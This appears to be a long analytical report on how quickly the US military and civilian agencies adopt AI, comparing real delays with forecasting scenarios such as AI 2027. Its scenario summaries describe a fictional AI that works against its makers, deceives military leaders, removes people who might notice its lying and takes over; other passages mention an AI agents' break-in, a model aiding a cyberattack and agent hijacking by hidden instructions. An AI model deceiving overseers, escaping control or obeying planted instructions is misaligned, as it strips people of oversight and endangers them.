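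The 203 days are not a fair test of the 30-day target, because they include setting up a new supplier, which is mostly a one-time job. OpenAI's next model may go through much faster now that the environment exists. To tell whether the Pentagon meets its target, outsiders would have to know which version of each model the platform runs and when it arrived. The memo requires monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

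Meeting the target would make a big difference for the Pentagon. If AI progress accelerated from 15 to 29 points a year on the scale used in earlier sections, the capability gap would grow from about 8 points to 16 for an institution with a 203-day delay, but only from 1.2 points to 2.4 for one with a 30-day delay. The smaller increase would be negligible in practice, although the Pentagon would still lack access to the stronger models that companies keep for themselves.

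### Access and use on GenAI.mil

Officials have given very different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil, the platform that now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. In June 2026, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September, another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million were "power users" who seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, an official was reported as saying that the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, which is more than Mazol's total for all time (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The officials must have been counting different things, or at least one of them was wrong.

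Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful of these numbers because it comes closest to measuring adoption. It suggests that about 57% of personnel had tried the platform and about 17% used it routinely. Some of those who had tried it but didn't use it routinely had probably logged in because they were told to. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that when the platform launched in December 2025, Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

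Even so, half a million regular users in nine months is very fast for an institution that needed 12 years to change a fitness test. About 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before. Michael convincingly explains that employees already knew chatbots from home, the old rules were unclear, and the Pentagon gave them a tool. His best example is an annual report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. This supports Sullivan's view that armed forces are in a hurry to use AI, but writing reports faster doesn't by itself make them better at fighting.

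In September the platform still covered only unclassified work, with secret and top-secret networks to follow. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use OpenAI's models for combat. A shortage of computing power may also hold the platform back. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the department doesn't have enough and should match the size of the model to the job. Michael says that classified work needs special data centres cut off from other networks, and the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for computing infrastructure in the 2027 budget. If the best models become more expensive to run, quick approval won't be enough to get them to everyone.

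### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The most ambitious attempt to change how the US military fights had barely begun by December 2026. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to combine buying equipment with fighting, so that soldiers and engineers can change the equipment as they learn. He said Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt, more than for any one kind of drone.

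A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders issued a list of deadlines on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress.
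- By 7 January 2027, send the president a choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach "initial operational capability", meaning that the command can start work.

Congress has to pass a law to create a command of this kind. The team's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act, but delegated powers may be weaker and a successor could take them back. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the new command. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, describes a memo of 1 October that orders the Army to create a command for autonomous systems.

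The case for the new command is that, unlike most reforms, it addresses culture. Army drone operators have worked under helicopter pilots, with less pay and status. Officers whose careers depend on drones will have a reason to argue for them, and a four-star commander can argue with the head of the Air Force as an equal. The command might also avoid Replicator's problem of split responsibilities.

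But having a single office does not guarantee success. The F-35 fighter programme has had one since 2001, yet Steckler notes that it ran more than a decade late and its cost rose by $250 billion. A new headquarters could also spend its first years arguing with the services about money and people. Even if it opens on schedule, it will not start work until October 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. Training units to fight in a new way would come after that.

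### How long does adoption take?

The delays fall into roughly three groups, which differ so much that an average would be meaningless:

| What the military adopts | Rough delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another company's chatbot | 7 to 9 months | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| Software built into operations | Up to 9 years for a new system, under 3 for a new kind of model inside it | Maven |
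| A new way of fighting | Over a decade in peacetime, perhaps 3 years in a war for survival | US Army drones since 2006, Ukraine since 2022 |

Access is the easiest to speed up, and the delay may already have fallen to weeks for new versions of models that the Pentagon has approved. But the delay for ChatGPT is measured from OpenAI's announcement. The military got access almost four years after ChatGPT's public release in 2022, and for most of that time no one had tried to provide it.

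The figures for software in operations come from a single system, Maven, and the upper one overstates how long adoption took, because parts of Maven were in use long before it reached every command. Nobody has published how long the military took to add Claude, how often it updates the model, or what difference these changes made to missions. This is the most important gap in the evidence. If adding a new model to Maven takes a few months, faster AI research would soon make American operations more capable. If each new model needs another two years of work, doubling the pace of research would leave the military much further behind.

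New ways of fighting take so long to develop that research outran them long ago. The Army had a promising way to combine drones and helicopters in 2006 but still didn't have a good one 19 years later, and a better AI model wouldn't have fixed that. War shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16 fighters, a design from the 1970s. The first didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine's pilots needed several more months before they could use them consistently.

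All of these numbers are rough and may not apply elsewhere. Steckler chose cases to illustrate barriers, so they aren't a representative sample. Most of the evidence is about the United States, which has more money and better access to frontier models than other countries, and Ukraine, which has been fighting for its existence. Militaries also classify much of the information that would settle the question. The January strategy has a classified annex, so the Pentagon could be adopting AI considerably faster, or less successfully, than it has announced.

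## How quickly have civilian agencies adopted AI?

American civilian agencies gave chatbots to many thousands of staff in 2025, but most of the other AI projects that they report are still in development or being piloted. The fullest study, Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026), draws mainly on the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish, federal job advertisements since 2016, White House memoranda, and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

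Agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Most entries aren't tools that staff rely on in their work, so the fivefold increase doesn't mean that adoption was very fast.

### What a "use case" counts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects agencies' lists of AI use cases every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Agencies must list a project while they are developing, buying, piloting or operating it, and for a year after they drop it.

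About 9% of the 2025 entries were for projects that agencies had already retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries whose stage was known had not got past the pilot stage. That leaves about a third, or roughly 1,200 uses, in operation. Some of these may not amount to adoption, because OMB counts a use as operational if an agency has authorised it, even if few people use it.

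The growth rate is also an unreliable measure of adoption, because it depends on what agencies count and which 2024 total the calculation starts from. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425 in a year after it started to include research projects that it used to leave out, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 50% in 2025 instead of nearly 70%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a growth rate of 105%, because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the percentages in the Brookings study imply about 2,130.

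Agencies also disagree about what to list. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally several times, while others left them out.

In other ways the count is too low. It leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, as well as any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) deployed. Agencies may also report each of 20 common uses just once, however many offices have it. These uses include drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The count may give a chatbot of that size no more weight than a pilot with a dozen users.

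The number of licences would be a better measure for common tools, though a licence only shows that someone has access. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate spreadsheet with estimates of this number.

### Large agencies and scarce skills

Agencies with more than 15,000 staff listed 76% of all uses in 2025, up from 69% the year before, and five agencies listed more than half. Brookings concludes that large agencies are scaling up more aggressively than small ones. This is probably true, but NASA accounts for much of the difference in growth. The average large agency's list grew by 85%, from 114 uses to 211. Without NASA, the growth was about 58%, compared with 50% at midsize agencies. Large agencies also have far more people and more kinds of work. An agency of 500 people with five uses has one for every 100 employees, and an agency of 100,000 would need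 1,000 uses to match that rate, more than any agency listed.

The shortage of skills is better documented. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job ads that the government has posted since 2016 mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, after the Biden administration began a hiring drive. Then the Trump administration cut the workforce, and between the start of 2025 and March 2026 agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists who had just joined were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation, though it is unclear how many left.

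Pay is one obstacle to hiring AI specialists. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* compares a ceiling of $195,200 for most federal salaries with median pay of over $500,000 at AI companies. The US Tech Force, a new programme that brings in about 1,000 technologists at a time, still received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But its recruits serve for only one or two years, so agencies will keep losing people who have just learned how the agency works.

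Too few staff can also lead to less careful adoption, according to an Agriculture Department IT official cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Oversight was already patchy. OMB requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about those precautions. Two Justice Department offices reported what seems to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classified it as high-impact. At the Small Business Administration, an inspector general called for better classification and an AI governance board, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

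### From need to authorised use

Suppose that a benefits agency wants an AI system to help its staff assess claims. It has to get through roughly five steps, though some can overlap:

1. Find the money. Agencies begin to prepare a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost. A central modernisation fund can pay sooner, but it requires long applications and generally expects agencies to repay it.
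2. Specify the system and choose a supplier. The agency defines what it needs, researches the market, invites offers and compares them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said an ordinary contract can take two years to award. Approval alone can take up to a year.
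3. Authorise it as secure. If the product runs in the cloud, a central programme called FedRAMP vets it for use across the government, and the agency then decides whether to authorise it for its own systems. Before the recent reforms, the FedRAMP stage took over a year on average, according to GSA (2025), the General Services Administration, which runs the programme and buys on behalf of other agencies.
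4. Sort out the data. The agency needs contract terms that protect its records and let it use the results. The disaster agency FEMA didn't obtain certain rights to the output of a system that assessed damage from aerial images, so it couldn't share the results with other agencies and states. If the agency wants to survey the public about its new system, it may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months.
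5. Test the system and train the staff. Neither GAO nor Brookings gives a usual time for this.

If the first three steps took the times given here and didn't overlap, they would last about four and a half years, but few purchases can be that slow. Federal News Network reports that the Pentagon's median time from inviting offers to awarding a contract fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022. These figures don't contradict the VA's leaders, because they exclude the time officials spend deciding what they want and getting permission to ask for it, and they include many routine orders. They suggest that much of the delay comes before offers are invited, at least at the Pentagon.

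Skipping steps also has drawbacks. FEMA used an existing contract to buy an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. As a result, it couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award. By February 2026 it had retired both this tool and the one for assessing damage, though GAO doesn't say why. The VA dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers before it went into production, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost. In all, three of the 13 purchases GAO studied had ended in retirement. The sample isn't representative, but some of the 3,600 uses will surely be retired too.

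### What has become faster since 2025

Central purchasing has mostly shortened the second step. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, which negotiates prices for the whole government, and by August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency that just wants a chatbot can use these terms instead of negotiating its own. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies several companies' models, and it tests new versions to check whether they are worth their often much higher prices. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued a standard clause for AI contracts around the end of September 2026. The clause should save some drafting, and VA officials had told GAO that their own standard wording was out of date.

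Budgeting may have become harder, however. OpenAI's first OneGov deal had a flat fee, but the new one charges for usage, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). The new deal replaces one that was about to expire, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Agencies can easily budget for a flat fee 18 months ahead, but it is much harder to predict how heavily staff will use a model that doesn't exist yet.

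GSA announced that the fast track for security had cut authorisation from over a year to about five weeks. But FedRAMP (2025) gives five weeks as the typical time for its own review of a service that an agency has already assessed. That excludes the supplier's preparation and the agency's assessment, so it probably isn't comparable with the earlier figure of over a year.

FedRAMP has still improved a lot. It averaged fewer than 50 authorisations a year for five years, then completed 144 in fiscal year 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to its own timeline. Its new process, called 20x, relies more on measurements of a product's security and less on written descriptions, and suppliers no longer need an agency sponsor. GSA (2025) gave priority to AI services that could meet the pilot requirements within two months.

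FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, produced its first pilot authorisations within four months, but the first certification under its permanent rules took more than 17 months. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, only recently became the first company to earn a full certification at the most common security level. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, have begun the process.

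Once a product is authorised, new models can reach agencies quickly. By 4 August 2026, agencies could use GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest family of models, through a version of ChatGPT that FedRAMP had already authorised. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of these models had helped carry out an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier. For chatbots, the delay in access may now leave little time to reconsider.

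The benefits agency gains less from this. It can buy a model more easily, but it still has to budget for the project, specify how the system should handle claims, connect it to old records and train people to use it.

### Is the delay peculiar to the United States?

British figures suggest that American contracting rules are not the only cause of delay. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, 70% were piloting or planning some, and 70% considered skills a barrier. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs in civil service recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before, and that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated. The survey is now three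 years old, and the British figures count organisations while the American ones count uses, so they can't show which country is ahead. But Britain has different procurement law and a different budget process, and still had more public bodies piloting or planning AI than using it, and too few people to run it. Reforming American contracts would therefore probably remove only part of the delay.

### Will the gap with companies widen?

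In April 2025 Vaintrob gave three reasons to expect companies to pull further ahead of the government: the causes of slow adoption are lasting, early adopters gain a compounding advantage from experience, and a fixed delay leaves the government further behind as progress accelerates. She thought the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if the government took more direct control of AI development, or if adoption became a top national priority.

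The first reason has only partly held up. She listed scarce talent, poor funding, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, legal burdens and incentives that punish staff for trying something new. Within about 18 months the government had made buying a chatbot much easier, so she was too pessimistic about procurement, at least for standard products. She was right about talent, which the job cuts made scarcer, and the budget cycle hasn't changed. Brookings found that staff still wouldn't risk an experiment without a supportive boss. DOGE may have made them more reluctant by linking AI to job cuts.

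Some of her readers pointed out that governments have advantages, since they hold enormous amounts of private data and can more easily afford the one-time cost of adapting a model to their work than a small business can. She replied that the data has to be accessible, and FEMA's trouble with data rights supports her point. Another reader suggested that AI agents could turn a short list of needs into a compliant tender and find people to evaluate the bids. That could save a lot of time, but only on the second step.

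There is less direct evidence for the compounding advantage. Vaintrob noted that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the difference was growing, but this measures hiring, not what anyone gained from AI. The best recent evidence is that agencies waste much of their experience. GAO studied purchases by four agencies and found that none of them systematically recorded what they learned. The VA kept no record of lessons from its failed suicide-prevention tool, though it had several similar projects. A company that learns from each project will pull ahead of an agency that starts afresh each time. But late adopters can benefit from other people's experience. An agency that buys ChatGPT today gets a product that millions of earlier users helped to improve.

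The arithmetic behind the third reason is correct, but the delay isn't fixed. It has fallen sharply for standard chatbots, so agencies could be closer to the frontier in 2026 than in 2024 even though the frontier is moving faster. Her reasoning holds better for custom systems, for which getting a contract alone can still take two years. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

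One reader doubted that adoption matters much for regulating AI, arguing that the obstacle is a lack of will to regulate and that agencies that depend on AI may be even less willing to restrict it. Vaintrob answered that good regulation needs both will and competence, and that a government without its own expertise would depend on its suppliers even more. The objection is a good reason not to treat every increase in adoption as progress, though it doesn't show that the gap will stay small.

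The gap is most likely to widen in the use of AI agents. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies are delaying or abandoning plans for agents because they have no clear guidance on how to secure them. The worry is reasonable, since attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page. But much of the recent progress in AI has been in long tasks that agents carry out by themselves. An agency that only lets models answer questions could therefore fall further behind each year, even if it gets the newest model within weeks of release.

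## How do the fast scenarios get past slow institutions?

The best-known scenarios of very fast AI progress don't assume that governments will adopt it quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pentagon held up by its procurement process and a Congress too slow to matter. Hardly any officials have access to the models that take over AI research. The government catches up only later, with AI far more capable than people doing much of the work.

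The fast scenarios include three answers to the argument that adoption is slow. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for anyone else to use its models. A crisis can make a state suspend its normal procedures. And AI can do the work of adoption by writing software and paperwork, running tests and training staff. There is good evidence for the first answer. The other two are partly right, but they leave some of the slowest steps in place.

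### Governments in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It measures the speed-up in OpenBrain's research by how much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI. Better algorithms make up about half of AI progress, so Kokotajlo and colleagues treat a 4x speed-up in algorithmic progress as roughly a doubling of the overall pace.

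| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.5x to 2x | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy slows the work |
| February 2027 | 3x | Officials see a model called Agent-2. The president decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its contract |
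| May 2027 | About 4x | The president has seen an early version of Agent-3. OpenBrain's staff need security clearances within two months |
| August 2027 | 25x | The White House draws up plans to take over rival companies' data centres and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's |
| October 2027 | About 50x | Officials join OpenBrain's leaders on a committee that oversees the company |

In January 2027, about 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do, and 50 of them work for the government. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the model in February. OpenBrain briefs the White House because the executive branch is the only part of the government that could realistically stop the company. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models only before they are deployed outside the company, so it learns nothing about models that OpenBrain keeps for itself.

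By August, the armed forces have tried older models for data analysis and surveillance, but they haven't connected the latest ones to the systems used to command troops. The government sets up the oversight committee two months later by amending the Pentagon's existing contract, after a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its own goals. By the end of 2027 the successor is advising members of the cabinet and military leaders. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual bureaucratic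 rules don't apply. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over industry, to shut down the five leading rivals' most advanced AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The economic zones also appear in this ending, and the Pentagon gets first priority for the new robots.

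Either way, the armed forces don't change how they fight until 2028, several months after AI has taken over AI research. Some institutions are slow even then. The American drug regulator, for example, approves new medicines at a speed that Kokotajlo and colleagues call "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)".

### A government project, or a slower race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the state a larger role. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will have some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so he doesn't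 think the project requires literal nationalisation. He expects the armed forces to then replace almost their whole arsenal within years, because superintelligence will probably have made it obsolete by the early 2030s.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", but argues that it will still act on an enormous scale once the danger is obvious.

The newest of the three scenarios, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), slows research down instead. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

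Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes the agreement with China in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and put the chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level spend years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

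This would give ministries and armies much more time, but only after two governments had done something very difficult very quickly. The technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and finding the chips would mean searching thousands of companies' records. The plan also assumes that America makes only good decisions, which is reasonable in a recommendation but makes it a poor guide to what a real government would do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028. He thought a government frightened of AI companies would be more likely to take them over, because voters dislike the companies and a takeover is the simplest thing to promise.

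### The company as first adopter

OpenBrain can speed up its research without a ministry adopting anything, because it builds the tool, uses it and benefits from it. It even keeps Agent-2 off the market, partly to concentrate on its own research. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast that the result is that AI becomes so important that everything else "just sort of gets steamrolled".

Real events support this part of the scenario. Anthropic's progress sped up in a year when a dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude off the department's main AI platform. To make progress, a company needs chips, electricity and the money to pay for them. It also needs the government not to stop it, which is a much weaker requirement than government adoption of its products.

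So slow adoption elsewhere probably won't prevent fast AI research. But a company adopting its own models first does nothing to help an army adopt them, and it widens the capability gap between the two. OpenBrain's staff had two months to get security clearances, which is quick by the Pentagon's standards. At the speed the scenario gives for September 2027, OpenBrain would make more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

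### Can AI do the work of adoption?

If AI can do almost any office job, it should be able to do the jobs that make adoption slow. Suppose an army needs 36 months to put a new AI system into regular use: 18 months for paperwork and software, six for testing, and 12 for training people and rewriting doctrine. AI makes the paperwork and software five times faster and the testing twice as fast. These numbers are invented, but the assumed speedups are fairly large.

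| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and software | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| Testing | 6 months | 3 months |
| Training and doctrine | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 36 months | 18.6 months |

The whole path is now about 1.9 times faster. By coincidence, METR's main estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is also about 1.9 times, so the two speedups almost exactly cancel out. On the capability scale used earlier, the army was 45 points behind when the frontier moved 15 points a year. With the frontier moving 29 points a year and the shorter delay, it is still 45 points behind.

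If research runs at five times its original speed, the frontier moves at 75 points a year and the gap grows to about 116 points. To keep the gap at 45, the army would have to finish adoption in 7.2 months, but training and doctrine alone take 12. Even if AI did all the paperwork, software and testing instantly, the gap would be 75 points. In this example, AI can make adoption at most three times faster unless it shortens training, so the army falls further behind if research speeds up by more than that.

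AI could surely shorten training for some jobs too. Steckler reports that US Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of training before flying real missions, while soldiers in Ukraine say that pilots of small drones need about three months to become minimally effective. A drone that can do more by itself needs a less skilled operator, and AI can also act as a tutor. If training and doctrine took six months instead of 12, the total would be 12.6 months, about 2.9 times faster than the original path. That speedup would more than keep up with today's acceleration but not with a fivefold one.

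The fivefold speed-up in paperwork could easily be too generous. The Pentagon's large saving on its annual report to Congress was in staff hours. Calendar time is harder to save, because documents spend much of it waiting for approval. Steckler says that Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, went to the House appropriators to discuss money for his new organisation, and they wanted a line-by-line account of how he would spend it. A chatbot could now produce such an account in minutes, but Shanahan needed room to experiment and couldn't know in advance what would work.

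Testing is also hard to speed up. The manufacturer of THAAD, an American missile defence system, won the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995. The first system reached the field in 2008, after years of failures that the company attributed to rushed development and poor quality control. Better simulations might have caught some of those faults earlier, but the missile would still have needed test launches. The Pentagon made the problem worse in May 2025, when it ordered cuts of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to the office's budget. AI could do some of the lost staff's work, if the remaining staff have time to check it.

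A more radical way to shorten training is to stop relying on people. Once one copy of a model has learned to fly a drone or plan an attack, every other copy can do it too, so an army of mostly autonomous machines wouldn't need 12 months to teach its soldiers a new doctrine. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, and it is the strongest reason to think that adoption could eventually become very fast. But it requires machines that don't exist yet and officers who agree to give up the jobs they built their careers on. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI persuades the officers and removes the people who might have noticed that it was lying.

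### Which barriers would give way?

Better AI and a major war would weaken different barriers. Steckler's cases suggest roughly how much AI could help with each of his eight barriers, though he doesn't sort them that way himself. The last column mostly follows his view of what would happen in a total war with a power such as China.

| Barrier | Would better AI ease it? | Would a total war ease it? |
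|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Yes, especially models that run on small computers | Partly, through more money and talent |
| Culture | Hardly, and it may increase resistance | Yes, after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | Partly, by preparing documents faster | Yes, quickly |
| Politics | Hardly | Yes, quickly |
| Industry | Partly, through better design and planning | Partly, but missing components stay missing |
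| Testing | Partly, through simulation | Yes for cheap systems, less for complex ones |
| Integration | Partly, through software and tutoring | Slowly |
| Oversight | Partly, by preparing decisions for commanders | Partly, but people would still approve strikes |

AI helps least with the cultural and political barriers to adoption, but war can lower those quickly. An army with both better AI and an urgent reason to use it would therefore adopt it much faster than an army with only one of them. The barriers most likely to remain are industry and integration, because factories would still need materials and units would still need time to practise.

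In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, superintelligent AI speeds up industry by managing it directly. In special economic zones, it watches factory workers through cameras, tells them how to install every part, and talks to every supplier by phone at once. They cite Elon Musk, who reportedly built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take this claim "with a massive grain of salt". Good management can plausibly speed up construction a lot, as this example suggests. But Musk could buy his chips from an existing industry, while a country without a battery industry needs more than better management, at least for the first few years.

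### What urgency did and didn't do in past wars

Past crises give some support to the idea that governments can bypass slow procedures in an emergency. The US government set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor and gave it broad power to redirect industry. More recently, Ukraine has approved new drones much faster. *Situational Awareness* adds the example of Covid. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within a few weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

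These cases mostly show how fast a state can spend money, give orders and drop rules, but it is slower at making things work. The rushed B-29 bomber had unreliable engines. Steckler also mentions the M-16 rifle, which the military fielded so hastily in Vietnam that marines had to rely on a weapon highly prone to failure. The United States also had two years to prepare for the Second World War while it supported other countries before joining the fighting, and a war that began tomorrow might not allow that much time.

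Iraq and Afghanistan are more worrying, because the military responded slowly even though the need was urgent. Troops asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but the vehicles took years to arrive, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delays. The Army and Marine Corps also waited several years before they began serious work on a new doctrine for fighting insurgents, which required no new technology, only a decision to rethink how they fought. Both wars were far from home and didn't threaten the country's survival, so the US military may respond faster in a larger war. But it could easily face another war like Iraq or Afghanistan.

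Drone production also depends on things that no decision can produce quickly. American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. Many drones on the Pentagon's own approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the country that supplies these parts. Ukraine has been trying for years to do without Chinese parts and still can't. High American wages are another problem. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

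Governments also have to recognise a crisis before they respond to it. The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent, is awkward for his argument because it started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939. The government set up a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full effort began only that December, more than two years after Einstein's letter. In *AI 2027*, about two years separate the first clumsy AI agents from an AI that does AI research better than any human. On that timeline, a government that reacted as slowly as Roosevelt's would start its crash programme around the time AI research no longer needed people.

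War is also easier to notice than a model inside a company. In the scenario, the White House takes a share in managing OpenBrain only after a theft by China, a startling acceleration in research and a leak to a newspaper. The real government has had warnings too, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but it hasn't taken over anyone's research. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have probably done more to hurry the Pentagon, and they have mostly sped up its purchases of drones and chatbots.

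### How the predictions have fared

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and found progress running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year in the scenario takes 13 to 17 months in reality. That is a very good result for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction, even allowing for the group having graded its own work. By November, METR's findings had led the group to judge that the acceleration of AI research was now ahead of the scenario.

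The detailed predictions about countries have been less accurate, and the August grading recorded misses on China's response. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, forces its companies to share their discoveries and gathers almost half of its AI computing power for a single project, much of it beside the world's largest nuclear power plant. China's response is important to the plot because fear of DeepCent is the main reason the White House doesn't slow OpenBrain down.

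The scenario underestimated how quickly the Pentagon would adopt AI. Its fictional Pentagon begins to hire OpenBrain directly in late 2026 and struggles to use its models. The real one signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025 and was using Claude in a war by early 2026. This is evidence that armed forces are not always slow, although adding a model to an existing targeting system is one of the easier forms of adoption. In the scenario, the government also favours one company, which is keen to please it, whereas the real Pentagon labelled a leading AI company a national security risk.

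The scenario has done well on overall pace, which is a fairer test than whether every event happened. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group traded some plausibility for detail, since a vague story is more likely to be true but gives people less to argue with.

Aschenbrenner's predictions follow a similar pattern. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked them in May 2026 and found that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had not. The AI companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for the kind of project he described. It had loosened export controls on chips, the opposite of what he wanted. Some of his deadlines don't arrive until 2027 or 2028, so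 he may still be right.

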